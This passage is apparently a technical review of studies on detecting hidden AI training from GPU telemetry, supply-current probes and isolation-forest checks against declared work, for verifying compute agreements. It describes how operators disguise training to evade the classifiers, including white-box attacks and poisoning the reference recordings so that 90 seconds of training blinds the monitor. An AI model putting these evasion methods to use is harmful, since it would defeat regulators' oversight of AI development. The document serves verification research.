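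In a harder test, the researchers held out each of 20 families of disguise in turn, fitting the classifier to ordinary workloads and the other families, then testing it on the one left out. The average detection rate was 95.2% across the 18 families in which the operator did not know how the classifier worked. It drops to 92.2% with the two white-box families included, in which the operator could examine the classifier and design the disguise around it.

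| Test | What the fitting data included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled cross-validation | Other runs, including most of the same disguises | 98.2% accuracy; 98.9% recall; 3.06% false positives |
| One undisguised workload left out | Other undisguised workloads | 97.6% accuracy |
| One strategy left out, 18 families without white-box access | Ordinary work and other disguises | 95.2% average detection |
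| One strategy left out, all 20 families | Ordinary work and other disguises | 92.2% average detection |
| White-box training of all weights, left out | Ordinary work and other disguises | 87.4% detection, averaged over 8 variants |
| White-box LoRA, left out | Ordinary work and other disguises | 42.6% detection, averaged over 3 variants |

Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly give 98.2% as the average for the held-out strategy tests with white-box cases. The correct average is 92.2%, which means that the classifier missed 7.8% of disguised training, more than four times the 1.8% that their figure implies. The mistake is understandable, because the telemetry paper's discussion also mentions 98.2% alongside robustness in leave-one-out tests. Kimpson and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* match the figures to the right tests.

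A separate 2026 workshop study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, found that power readings alone could distinguish language model training from inference on a single GPU. Its classifier learned only from training runs of Llama models, then measured how far other power traces were from those runs. Traces from training Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the Llama runs, and traces from inference were farther away. But traces from training ResNet-50, an image classifier, were also farther away, so such a check could miss training that doesn't involve language models.

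### GPU models missing from the fitting data

Inspectors may need to monitor a GPU model they have no recordings of. To test whether the classifier works in that case, Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to recordings from eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. In the paper's table, accuracy was 100% on eight models and 99.8% on the B200, but the text gives the B200 figure as 99.4%.

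These scores are higher than the 98.2% for familiar GPUs, although unfamiliar GPUs should be harder to classify. One reason may be that the same programs ran on several GPU models, so the classifier had already seen most of the workloads on other hardware. The collection also includes several closely related models, such as the two versions of the A100. The researchers don't say whether the test included disguised runs, which would also affect the comparison.

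The classifier was less accurate when it was fitted to just one GPU model and tested on another. Accuracy was above 90% when both were datacentre models, but often below 50% when it was fitted to a consumer laptop card and tested on a datacentre model. A likely reason is that the laptop card has only 6 GB of memory, so many datacentre workloads would have readings far outside the range in its recordings.

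Rahman and Tajdari don't consider this a problem for governance, because a regulator could collect recordings from many GPU models. That is reasonable for NVIDIA hardware, but the study doesn't cover chips from other makers, such as AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs, whose telemetry may differ.

### Five rounds of disguise and refitting

In each round, the researchers first acted as the operator, writing disguised training programs to exploit weaknesses in the current classifier. They then acted as the verifier and refitted the classifier with recordings of these programs added to its data. In some rounds they also added features, including cumulative energy and the relationship between power and memory use.

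The ranges below run from the least detected strategy to the most detected. In the first round, the earlier classifier was trained only on undisguised workloads.

| Round | Broad type of disguise | Detection by the earlier classifier | After refitting, with the strategy in the fitting data | After refitting, with the strategy left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the GPU is used | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
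| 2 | Reducing memory use or imitating other work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining several disguises | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Disguising training spread across GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Using knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The earlier classifier's results are the closest to what a verifier would face when an operator first uses a new type of disguise. It detected the hardest strategy at most 20% of the time in three of the five rounds, and less than half the time in round 3. Refitting didn't always help with the next type of disguise. In round 3, the classifier refitted in round 2 detected 48–57% of the disguises, while the original classifier, which had no disguises in its fitting data, detected 52–60%. The benefit was clearer by round 4, when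 the original classifier detected the hardest single-GPU strategy 19% of the time and the refitted one detected it 83% of the time.

The 100% scores after refitting are weak evidence because the fitting data included the same disguise strategies. The pooled recall of 98.9% is a more reliable estimate of performance on familiar strategies because it comes from runs that were not in the fitting data.

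The held-out results fall in between. For these, the verifier has recordings of related strategies but not of the one being tested. According to the main text, the fitting data included every other strategy, but according to an appendix, it included only those from the same and earlier rounds. If the main text is right, the classifier tested on a first-round disguise was also fitted to data from the four later rounds.

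An average over families can also hide a serious weakness, because an operator can choose whichever disguise works best. Among strategies without white-box access, the least detected came from the first round. The classifier detected it only 59% of the time, even when the fitting data included related disguises.

Every run in these tests was training, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The results by round omit false-positive rates, so they can't show whether refitting improved detection partly by flagging more permitted work.

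In the fifth round, Rahman and Tajdari gave the operator access to the round 4 classifier's internals. The resulting disguises evaded that classifier up to 94% of the time. They call this a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier, though parties to an agreement might insist on inspecting the classifier anyway.

The 43% and 87% detection rates are for a classifier refitted after those attacks. The operator had studied only the earlier version. The researchers leave further white-box rounds to future work, including whether an operator with such access could always find another way to evade detection.

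### Training spread across several GPUs

Large models need many GPUs, so multi-GPU results matter more to a verifier than single-GPU results. Rahman and Tajdari tested four families of disguise for multi-GPU training. When they left each family in turn out of the data used to fit the classifier, it still detected 99.6–100% of that family.

They attribute this partly to the data that GPUs exchange during training, which creates patterns different from those of inference. They write that the classifier learned to recognize traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, but none of the nine signals measures that traffic. The two traffic readings cover PCIe, the connection to the host computer, and the researchers list NVLink throughput as a signal that a more complete monitor could add. The classifier may have detected the exchanges indirectly, through changes in power or utilization.

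These experiments used at most eight GPUs in one machine and trained models with up to 70 billion weights. A frontier training run involves many machines connected by other kinds of network, which could produce different telemetry. The disguises all ran through PyTorch, and an operator who wrote custom GPU programs might be able to change the GPU's behaviour in ways the study didn't test.

### Whether higher energy use exposes training

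Rahman and Tajdari argue that detection has a lasting advantage because no disguise can remove the energy that training uses. Since training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, they conclude that it also takes three times as much energy. An operator can spread this energy use out or do less training, but can't avoid it while still updating the weights.

A lower speed can offset that cost, because average power, apart from what the chip uses when idle, is

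P = e × v

where e is the energy per token and v is the number of tokens per second. If training uses three times as much energy per token, an operator can match the power of inference by processing a third as many tokens per second.

Under the three-to-one rule, a GPU that normally serves 9,000 tokens a second would draw the same average power if it instead trained on 3,000 tokens a second, or if it served 6,000 and trained on 1,000. To detect the difference from energy use, the verifier would need to know how many tokens the GPU had served, and none of the nine signals provides that count.

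The energy argument therefore implies a limit on how much training an operator can do, but it doesn't rule out training slowly. In the mixed case, the GPU trains on 1,000 tokens a second instead of 3,000, so the same training would take three times as long or need three times as many GPUs.

Rahman and Tajdari expect such costs to make hiding uneconomic for frontier models, but they didn't measure how much their disguises slowed training. Gargiulo and Kulp found that four disguises of their own cut training speed by 28–69%. A 69% drop would stretch a 100-day run to nearly 11 months. That delay could deter a company racing its competitors, but perhaps not a government with spare chips and no deadline.

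The three-to-one rule also assumes that training and inference use the same energy per operation. This is a reasonable approximation for prefill, which is mostly arithmetic, but not for decode. Take a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights on an H200:

- Training on one token takes 48 billion operations, or about 0.12 milliseconds if the GPU runs at 40% of its peak speed.
- Generating one token for a single user means fetching 16 GB of weights from memory, which takes at least 3.3 milliseconds.

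Even if the GPU drew only half as much power during decode as during training, generating a token would use about 14 times as much energy as training on one. Serving many users together spreads each fetch of the weights over many tokens, which can make generating a token use less energy than training on one.

Energy per operation varies even when the arithmetic is similar. Kimpson and colleagues measured two configurations of a language model layer on an A100, both with 8-bit weights, and one used 26% more energy per operation than the other.

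The energy argument also fits poorly with the proposed two-stage classifier. The second forest, which decides between training and inference, leaves out average power because it varies between chips and an operator can imitate it. In a window of fixed length, cumulative energy is average power multiplied by time, so it has the same weaknesses. Energy would be more useful for checking a site's total work over weeks or months, if the verifier also had a trustworthy record of the work the site had declared.

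### Whether the readings are genuine

All of these results depend on the GPU's readings being genuine. This is reasonable to assume when a cloud company monitors its customers, but much less so when an outside regulator monitors a datacentre's owner, who could replay readings recorded during real inference while the GPU was training. The classifier would correctly label those readings as inference, so better detection of disguised workloads wouldn't help.

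Rahman and Tajdari recognize this problem and set three requirements for a monitoring system. The readings must come from a part of the hardware or firmware that the operator can't alter. The GPU must sign each reading with a key built into the hardware and include a number it never reuses, so that nobody can pass off an old reading as new. There must also be proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software with a version that labels everything as inference.

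The study tested none of these protections. Kimpson and colleagues write that the necessary tamper-resistant connections and verified monitoring firmware don't yet exist. The reported detection rates therefore apply to an operator who changes how a program runs but does not alter the readings.

A separate power meter can partly check the GPU's telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 and measured the computer's power use with a smart plug. For undisguised workloads, each additional watt in the telemetry corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall, so the GPU's power readings were fairly accurate when nobody had tampered with them.

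The plug also measured power use that the GPU's telemetry did not cover. With ordinary neural networks and scientific programs, the rest of the computer used about 68–80 watts. Some disguises raised this to 180–230 watts by using the CPU heavily. A verifier with both measurements could notice the extra power, although it would be harder to isolate at a site with thousands of machines.

Another approach avoids the GPU's own readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes giving the GPU known calculations and timing them, since other work on the chip can slow them down. A second test checks whether data is in the GPU's memory by measuring how fast it can be accessed. These measurements don't rely on trusted firmware or the vendor's counters, but they mainly indicate how heavily the GPU is used. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the tests still run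 on hardware the operator controls.

Rahman has since proposed a follow-up project that uses separate sensors. In his Manifund funding proposal, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, he writes that weaknesses in NVIDIA's software and the host's operating system could let an operator forge the telemetry. The new system would use a thermal camera, microphones, temperature and magnetic sensors, and a Rogowski coil, which would measure supply current. At the listed prices, the sensors and recording equipment cost about $1,300, compared with about $11,200 for the computers they would monitor.

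The proposal doesn't yet include results. Rahman plans to run the workloads from the telemetry study as well as new ones, which would allow a direct comparison between the two methods. But the test system would use six RTX 3090s, which are consumer cards, and the telemetry classifier often failed on datacentre GPUs after being fitted to a consumer card. Sensor readings may have the same problem, so the project would also need recordings from datacentre hardware to show that the method works there.

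## Training versus inference from an external current probe

A current probe on the supply cable avoids the problem of forged telemetry. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp reported using current alone to separate training, inference and non-AI work on one NVIDIA H200 with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2% with telemetry, but they separated only two classes and mostly tested familiar workloads, so the two figures don't show which sensor is better.

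### The recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp put a Rogowski coil on the GPU's auxiliary power cable and recorded its output in five-second traces. They took about 9.8 million readings a second, so each trace holds about 49 million. A probe there misses any current the GPU draws through its motherboard slot, as Kimpson points out about a similar setup.

The study covered 93 workloads, each recorded ten times. Of these, 68 came from running each of 17 open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, in four ways.

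| Workload | Class | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes only | Inference | 170 |
| Training all the weights | Training | 170 |
| LoRA | Training | 170 |
| Training with gradient accumulation | Training | 170 |
| 25 other workloads | Non-AI | 250 |

Except in the gradient accumulation runs, each model used the same batch size for training and inference, usually eight sequences of 512 tokens. If training had used larger batches, a classifier could have learned to recognize the batch size instead of the training workload.

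The non-AI workloads are mostly single operations run repeatedly, such as sorting, copying memory or multiplying matrices. Neural networks also use several of these operations, so a classifier can't treat matrix multiplication as a sign of AI. But none of the workloads is a complete application, such as a weather simulation or a video renderer, and together they cover only a small part of what GPUs do outside AI.

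### From current to a label

The researchers reduced each trace to 30 features, none of which depends on the absolute size of the current. Twenty-two describe the spectrum, including the share of the signal's power in each of 14 frequency bands between 20 Hz and 8 MHz. The other eight describe the envelope, which is the strength of the fluctuations in successive 2-millisecond frames. They include how often the envelope repeats and how much of the time it is quiet.

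The coil can't sense slow changes, but the envelope partly makes up for this. If a training step repeats once a second, the coil can't directly register the rise and fall in average current. It can register the rapid fluctuations, and these weaken during the quiet part of each step, so their envelope still shows the rhythm.

Two random forests then classify the trace, the first separating AI from non-AI work and the second separating training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp tested them with five-fold cross-validation, keeping all recordings of each language model in the same fold, and averaged the results over four ways of splitting the data. Accuracy was 96.6%, compared with 54.8% for always guessing "training", and macro-F1 was 0.955.

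An accuracy of 96.6% means about 32 errors in 930 traces. At a site that has declared only inference, the most important error is mistaking inference for training, and accuracy and macro-F1 don't determine how often that happened. If all 32 errors were inference traces labelled as training, the classifier would have mislabelled 19% of the inference traces. It could also have got the same two scores without mislabelling any inference traces, if half the errors were training traces labelled as inference and half were non-AI traces labelled as inference.

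The test models were new to the classifier, but the fitting data often included closely related models. For example, three of the 17 models belong to the Qwen3 family, and the split could put one in the test data and the other two in the fitting data. Kimpson describes the 97% as accuracy on unseen model families, but the split guarantees only unseen models. The test used only one card, so it doesn't cover other GPU models.

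### Why a much slower sensor is almost as accurate

Gargiulo and Kulp repeated the test at lower sampling rates. Cutting the rate 256-fold lowered accuracy by only two percentage points.

| Readings per second | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9,766,000 | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 1,221,000 | 95.8% | 0.944 |
| 305,000 | 96.1% | 0.948 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

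Accuracy was lower at 76,000 readings a second than at 38,000, so small differences between rows probably mean little.

A sensor that takes 38,000 readings a second can measure frequencies up to about 19 kHz. In the spectra, frequencies above 20 kHz hold only 0.41% of the signal's power in the forward pass, 0.45% in the backward pass, 1.47% in the optimizer update and 0.39% in inference. The slowest setting therefore discards six of the 30 features but almost none of the signal. In separate recordings of an H200, Kimpson similarly found that 99.3% of the variation in a training trace was below 20 kHz.

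A sensor this fast would be cheap, since an ordinary computer sound card takes 44,100 or 48,000 readings a second. Access is a bigger obstacle, because someone has to attach a coil to each GPU's power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* expects that real agreements will rarely allow measurements this close to the hardware. The results also don't apply to a building's meter, which takes readings far less often.

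Kimpson reanalysed Gargiulo and Kulp's traces at 200,000 readings a second, using 25 features, and got a lower accuracy of 90.8% and a lower macro-F1 of 0.891. The lower sampling rate doesn't explain the drop, because Gargiulo and Kulp reached 94.9% with even fewer readings. The choice of features and other details of the analysis may therefore change the scores by several percentage points. Kimpson also recorded 300 new traces using the same design, and a classifier fitted to them reached a macro-F1 of 0.933 on workloads left out of the fitting data. The method clearly works when someone else uses it, although 97% may be close to its upper limit.

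### The signal of the optimizer update

The phases of training differ most clearly below 200 Hz. The weight update is quieter than the forward and backward passes and has more of its signal at lower frequencies. This fits the update's heavy memory traffic.

The update's share above 20 kHz is larger than that of the other phases, which seems to contradict this. The likely explanation is that each share is relative to that phase's own total, so constant background noise makes up a larger share when the main signal weakens.

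A difference in the spectra doesn't prove that the classifier relies on it. Gargiulo and Kulp say only that training appears to be particularly recognizable through the update. Their experiments with disguised training are stronger evidence that the classifier relies on the update, because it had the most trouble when the update was hardest to see.

### Disguising training as inference

The researchers made 680 recordings of training programs altered to look like inference, with 170 in each of four broad categories. Programs in the first category split the weight update into pieces, and those in the second throttle training. Those in the third and fourth dilute training with inference, but those in the fourth use LoRA, so the update they have to hide is much smaller.

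They then added disguised traces to the fitting data, leaving out one category at a time and testing the classifier on the omitted category. Detection was at least 99% for three of the four categories, but between 48% and 88% for diluted LoRA.

Even at the upper figure, the classifier missed 12% of these recordings. The fitting data for this test included ordinary training diluted with inference, so examples of a closely related disguise were not enough to make detection reliable.

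Much of the difficulty comes from the features. Each one summarizes a whole five-second recording, so an update that fills only a very small part of it barely changes the summary. A classifier can therefore miss a clear signal by averaging it with several seconds of inference.

### An added rule that looks for the update

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches each recording for a single update. It measures the strength of the current's fluctuations in frames of half a millisecond and calculates

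depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median)

If the strength is typically 10 units and its lowest 20-millisecond average is 3.2, the depth is 0.68, about the median for the diluted LoRA traces. Forward and backward passes are fairly steady and have a depth close to zero.

A GPU that briefly goes idle also produces a deep dip. The rule excludes these dips by requiring more than half of the signal's power around the lowest point to be below 10 kHz. Most updates meet this requirement, whereas an idle GPU's signal is mainly high-frequency noise and a steady 500 kHz tone. A sensor taking 38,000 readings a second couldn't register that tone, and the tests at lower sampling rates cover only the ordinary recordings. The cheap sensor that is good enough for the random forests may therefore not work for this rule.

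When a recording meets both conditions and the second forest has labelled it as inference, the rule changes the label to training. The rule can't correct a training recording that the first forest has labelled as non-AI work. With the rule, detection of diluted LoRA rose to at least 98%.

The researchers set the minimum depth without using any disguised recordings. They took candidate values from ordinary training traces and chose the smallest that caused no new false alarms on the 420 ordinary inference and non-AI traces. This minimum was between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on which data they used to fit the forests.

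This procedure guarantees that the rule adds no false alarms on those 420 traces, so finding none there is not evidence that the rule is safe. The researchers also ran a fairer test, in which they chose the minimum depth using some of the ordinary recordings and counted false alarms on the rest.

| Classifier used with the rule | False alarms added on held-out recordings |
|---|---|
| Fitted only to ordinary traces | 0.6 percentage points |
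| Fitted to disguises, tested on an unfamiliar disguise | 2.5 percentage points |
| Fitted to disguises, tested on unfamiliar language models | 1.4 percentage points |

In the test where detection had been 48–88%, the rule catches most of the disguised LoRA that the forests missed, but it wrongly flags 2.5 percentage points more of the permitted recordings, or about one more in every 40. Some increase was likely, because the permitted recording with the deepest update-like dip largely determines the minimum depth, and new recordings can contain deeper dips.

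The 98% figure is also weaker evidence of how the method would handle unanticipated workloads than the 99% figures for the other categories, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with diluted LoRA in mind and applied it only to that category. They don't claim that their four categories cover everything an operator could do.

### What disguise costs the operator

The researchers measured the cost of each category on four of the 17 models, as

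penalty = 1 − (tokens per second with disguise ÷ tokens per second when training all the weights openly)

The penalties ranged from 28% to 69%. An operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPUs to keep its original pace.

Diluted LoRA, the hardest category to detect, was 34–69% slower than training all the weights. This understates the slowdown for an operator who would have used LoRA anyway, because undisguised LoRA is generally much faster than training all the weights. On the other hand, the figure counts all the time spent on inference as lost. A company with real customers could use their requests as the cover and would lose much less.

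LoRA is also mainly a way of adapting an existing model. It would therefore be less of a problem for an agreement that only prevents training new frontier models from scratch than for one that also restricts modifying existing models.

### How the recording conditions affect the 97%

Every program except the idle workload ran in a continuous loop that kept the GPU busy for the whole recording. This prevented a classifier from identifying inference by pauses that the training programs lacked. But real inference servers wait for requests, and real training runs stop to load data or save their weights. The 97% figure doesn't account for these interruptions and is probably too high for a server with irregular traffic, because a pause between requests and an optimizer update both make the current quieter. The added rule has the same limitation, since the researchers calibrated it with recordings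 of an idle GPU but not of inference that stops and starts.

Every five-second training trace also contained at least one complete update. When using gradient accumulation, the researchers limited the number of small batches per update for some models so that a full cycle would fit. One cycle took 1.24 seconds for two of the larger models, so a trace could hold about four updates. If a run took 20 seconds per step, about three in four traces would contain no update. The classifier would then have to recognize training from the forward and backward passes alone, and the 97% result doesn't measure how well it could do that.

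This is a serious limitation for an inspector who takes one short recording. It matters less to a verifier who monitors the GPU continuously, because a training run has to keep updating its weights and the verifier doesn't have to catch every update. Requiring a complete update therefore inflates the accuracy for a single recording more than it inflates the chance of detecting a long run.

The inference recordings contain prefill but not decode, which uses most of the energy in inference, according to *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025). Including decode could have raised or lowered the accuracy. Prefill is a hard test because it performs the same calculations as the forward pass of training, and decode might be easier to distinguish from training. But memory speed limits both decode and the optimizer update, and the drop in power when a server moves from prefill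 to decode could look like the start of an update. Kimpson found that two classifiers fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's traces never mistook decode for training, but prefill and decode were recorded in separate runs, so those traces didn't include the transition between them.

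## Checking a GPU's current against declared work

Classifiers that separate training from inference did worst on disguises they had not been fitted on. A verifier can avoid needing examples of training by learning only what the operator's declared work looks like and flagging anything else. Scher and Thiergart proposed this approach in 2024. In November 2026, Kimpson tested it on the current drawn by one H200 GPU. Kimpson had found no earlier experiment that tried it with a sensor outside the chip.

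### Recording the permitted work

Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal, the operator runs its usual permitted workloads, such as inference with its most popular models, while inspectors check the code and record signals such as power draw and network traffic. The verifier later compares new readings with these recordings. Inspectors need to see the code again only if the readings stop matching or the operator introduces a new kind of work.

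The recordings come from the operator's own chips and software, so the verifier doesn't have to assume that patterns learned on one machine will hold on another. Cheating should also be harder, because the operator would have to make training look like a particular model being served in a particular way. A general classifier may be fooled if the operator just makes training look less like training, for example by slowing it down.

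The operator can also keep more of its data secret, because a model produces much the same signal whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. Inspectors can watch it process harmless data and never see the sensitive data it handles later. They would still have to be sure that the code they read was the code that ran. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limited communication home, so that what they learn doesn't leak.

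### Kimpson's recordings

Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil around the GPU's auxiliary power cable and recorded the current for a total of 23.4 hours across 62 runs. All the AI workloads used one small transformer with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of decode, prefill and idling.

The training was hidden in five ways. In time-sharing, the GPU alternates between training and inference. In co-location, two programs run side by side, with training taking about 25%, 50% or 75% of the GPU's time. The other three change the timing of the training steps or lower the GPU's power limit.

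Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each to 25 features, adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp.

### How an isolation forest scores a window

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate one item from the rest. Kimpson used a standard version, scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, which builds each tree as follows:

1. Take 256 windows at random from the recordings of declared work.
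2. Pick one feature at random, then a random value between the lowest and highest that these windows have for it. Split the windows into those below the value and those above.
3. Split each group again in the same way, until every window is alone or has been through eight splits.

Kimpson's forest has 500 such trees. To score a new window, the software passes it down every tree and counts the splits before it reaches the end of a branch. If a branch ends with several windows still together, the software adds the average number of further splits needed to separate them. An unusual window takes few splits to isolate because it has few neighbours.

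*RIFT* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, describes how the standard method turns this count into a score. In symbols, the score is

s = 2^(−h ÷ c)

where h is the window's average number of splits over all the trees, and c is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 windows. A window that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes 5.1 splits scores 0.71.

The isolation forest can be fitted without any examples of training workloads. Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the method in *Isolation Forest* (2008) and reported that it works well even when the fitting data contains no anomalies.

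However, the score is a poor measure of how far a window lies outside the declared work. Suppose the declared windows range from 10 to 30 on some feature. Every split on that feature falls between 10 and 30, so new windows at 35 and 90 always land on the same side and get the same score if their other features match.

### Setting the threshold

The verifier still has to decide which scores are too high. Kimpson set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from separate recordings of declared work, made on another day. These recordings contained 340 windows, half from decode and half from idling, or about 28 minutes in all. The threshold was 0.629, which corresponds to about 6.9 splits, and 17 windows scored above it.

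If later declared work had the same range of scores, the monitor would wrongly flag 5% of windows. On the test day it flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. These rates were lower because the idle recording used to set the threshold had unusually high scores, above those of decode, which raised the threshold.

### Detection and false alarms

The forest flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing a complete training step in every group of disguises, and all of those with co-location. These rates come mainly from recordings that Kimpson used to develop the method, although none of the data used to fit the forest came from training workloads.

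Kimpson also ran the forest as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings set aside for testing. The monitor scored a new five-second window every second, started an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows, and ended the alarm after five unflagged windows in a row. The recordings included 188 complete episodes, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, of training hidden within declared inference by time-sharing.

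The monitor detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. At least two of those seconds come from the alarm rule, which requires three flagged windows that start a second apart. Kimpson counted 47 episodes as detected because an alarm was already on when training began, and the median delay excludes them. None of the episodes used co-location, so the continuous test covers only one of the five disguises.

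The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for about 95% of that time. Declared inference ran for only 28.5 minutes, all of it decode, and caused no alarms. Because the test was so short, the true false-alarm rate during decode could be as high as 6.3 an hour (the upper 95% limit), or about 150 a day for one GPU decoding continuously. The test day included no declared prefill, so the false-alarm rate for prefill is unknown.

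The results didn't depend much on the settings. The monitor still detected every episode when Kimpson set the threshold anywhere from the 90th to the 99th percentile, or changed how many windows had to be flagged to anywhere between two of three and five of five.

A conventional classifier did nearly as well when Kimpson fitted it to labelled recordings of training and declared work from the same GPU. It caught all 188 episodes and all the co-located training, even though its fitting data had no examples of co-location. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of decode windows, compared with 0.6% for the isolation forest. Checking against declared work therefore helps mainly by reducing the kinds of recordings the verifier needs, rather than by detecting more training.

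### A thin margin

Hidden training scored only slightly above the threshold. Declared windows scored 0.39 to 0.68, while training and non-AI work scored 0.66 to 0.71. The ranges overlap only because the first window of each decode run scored unusually high.

The hardest run to separate was the co-located one in which training took half the GPU's time and neither program paused. Its lowest-scoring window scored 0.658, which is 0.029 above the threshold and corresponds to about 6.2 splits instead of 6.9. The threshold is uncertain because it is based on one decode run and one idle run. When Kimpson repeatedly resampled those two runs, the threshold varied from 0.545 to 0.641, and at 0.641 the gap would be only 0.017.

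### Loud and silent failures

The verifier's reference consists of recordings of declared work. The fitting recordings are used to build the forest, and the threshold recordings are used to decide which scores are too high. Kimpson compared four versions of the reference to see what happens when inspectors leave something out of it.

| Fitting recordings | Threshold recordings | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
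|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 100% of co-location windows flagged; all 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode, idle | Decode, idle | Not reported | 100% of prefill windows flagged | Loud |
| Decode | Decode | 100% of co-location windows flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Decode | Decode, idle | No co-location windows flagged; all 188 episodes missed | No alarms on decode or idle | Silent |

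When the monitor fails by raising alarms on honest work, the verifier can see that something is wrong. With decode alone in both parts, the monitor was in alarm almost all the time the GPU was idle. It technically caught the hidden training, but an alarm was already on at the start of 164 of the 188 episodes. There were only four false alarms on idle work, but each lasted a very long time, so counting false alarms would have hidden the problem. A verifier should therefore also track the share of time the monitor spends in alarm.

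A silent failure misses hidden training without raising alarms on declared work. In the last row, the forest was fitted without recordings of an idle GPU, so idle windows get very high scores. Because half the threshold recordings are idle, the top 5% of scores all come from idle windows, and the threshold rises from 0.629 to 0.786. Hidden training scores below that, so it is missed. Prefill is also missing from the fitting recordings, which would normally cause a loud failure, but it too scores below the raised threshold.

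### How 90 seconds of training can blind the monitor

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while inspectors record the reference. The percentile rule makes this easy because it sets the threshold below the top 5% of scores. Once training supplies that 5%, the threshold rises to the level of training scores.

If there are n honest windows and the rule allows a share α of windows above the threshold, the number of training windows needed is about

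k = α × n ÷ (1 − α)

With 340 honest windows and α at 5%, k is 0.05 × 340 ÷ 0.95, or 17.9. In Kimpson's experiment, adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 28 minutes of honest recordings reduced detection of the hardest co-located run to zero. The attack needs fewer windows when the percentile is stricter, and four were enough when α was 1%.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) analyses a closely related threshold rule and reports the same effect on nine datasets unrelated to GPUs. When the reference data contains a few unnoticed outliers that score higher than normal data, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more real outliers. The paper's theory covers only accidental contamination, so a deliberate attacker could do more damage.

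Training in the fitting recordings also does harm, but in a different way, by making the forest treat training as normal and give it lower scores. When Kimpson added 50 windows of training to 680 honest ones, about 7% of the total, the forest no longer flagged any of a separate run that trained all the model's weights, though it still flagged all of a LoRA run. The hardest co-located run went completely undetected only when training made up about 60% of the fitting recordings, so that disguise is much easier to protect by contaminating the threshold recordings instead.

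### Protecting the reference

Kimpson's main recommendation is that inspectors witness the reference recordings being made, under conditions in which the operator can't train. Kimpson made all the reference recordings in the experiment, so it didn't test how to do this. Kimpson likens the problem to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors compare a warhead with a template and the hard part is proving that the template is genuine. A classifier fitted to other recordings might help detect training in the reference, but one that Kimpson tried also flagged all the declared prefill.

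Inspectors could adapt a check suggested by Bashari and colleagues, who examine the highest-scoring items in the reference by hand and remove only confirmed outliers. Removing every high score automatically would also discard some normal data and cause too many false alarms. For Kimpson's monitor, inspectors would have to establish what the GPU was doing during the 20 or so highest-scoring windows. This check would probably not reveal training in the fitting recordings, because the forest gives such training ordinary scores.

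The verifier can also run known training on the GPU and check that the monitor flags it. This control test immediately exposes the silent failure in the table, where the monitor flagged 0.17% of openly run training instead of 100%. It doesn't expose the 90-second attack, because openly run training scores slightly higher than the hardest co-located run. When the monitor missed all of that run, it still flagged more than 99.6% of openly run training. Kimpson therefore recommends using control workloads that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training might, such as training co-located with inference. The verifier still needs examples of disguised training to test the monitor, though not to build it.

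### Recordings from different days

Scher and Thiergart left open whether a workload's signal stays the same over time. In Kimpson's decode recordings from four different days, the signal was stable. The monitor flagged 5 of 850 windows, each the first in its run. However, three of the five runs were part of the reference, and the other two were recorded on the same day.

A reference from just one day did much worse. Kimpson built small references from ten windows of a single decode run, about four minutes of data. On average, they flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of the remaining windows from the same run. These references were much shorter than the main one and used a different threshold rule, so the figures don't predict the main monitor's false-alarm rate, but they do support recording the reference over several sessions, as Kimpson did for the fitting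 recordings.

Idling was less consistent. The monitor flagged 9% of the idle windows used to set the threshold but only 0.1% of those recorded the day before. The measuring equipment may be partly responsible, because it had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to measure properly. These can appear in a recording as false lower frequencies. Kimpson estimates that these false frequencies could contribute up to 13 times as much variation as the genuine signal when the GPU is idle, but at most 0.32% as much during training. Since idling largely sets the threshold, different equipment could change the results.

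### What an alarm means

An alarm means only that the GPU did something unlike its declared work. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, which is correct if the rule is that the operator must declare everything. The monitor also flagged every window of a run that performed the steps of training but discarded each update. Training and non-AI work have nearly the same range of scores, so a higher score doesn't mean the work is more likely to be training.

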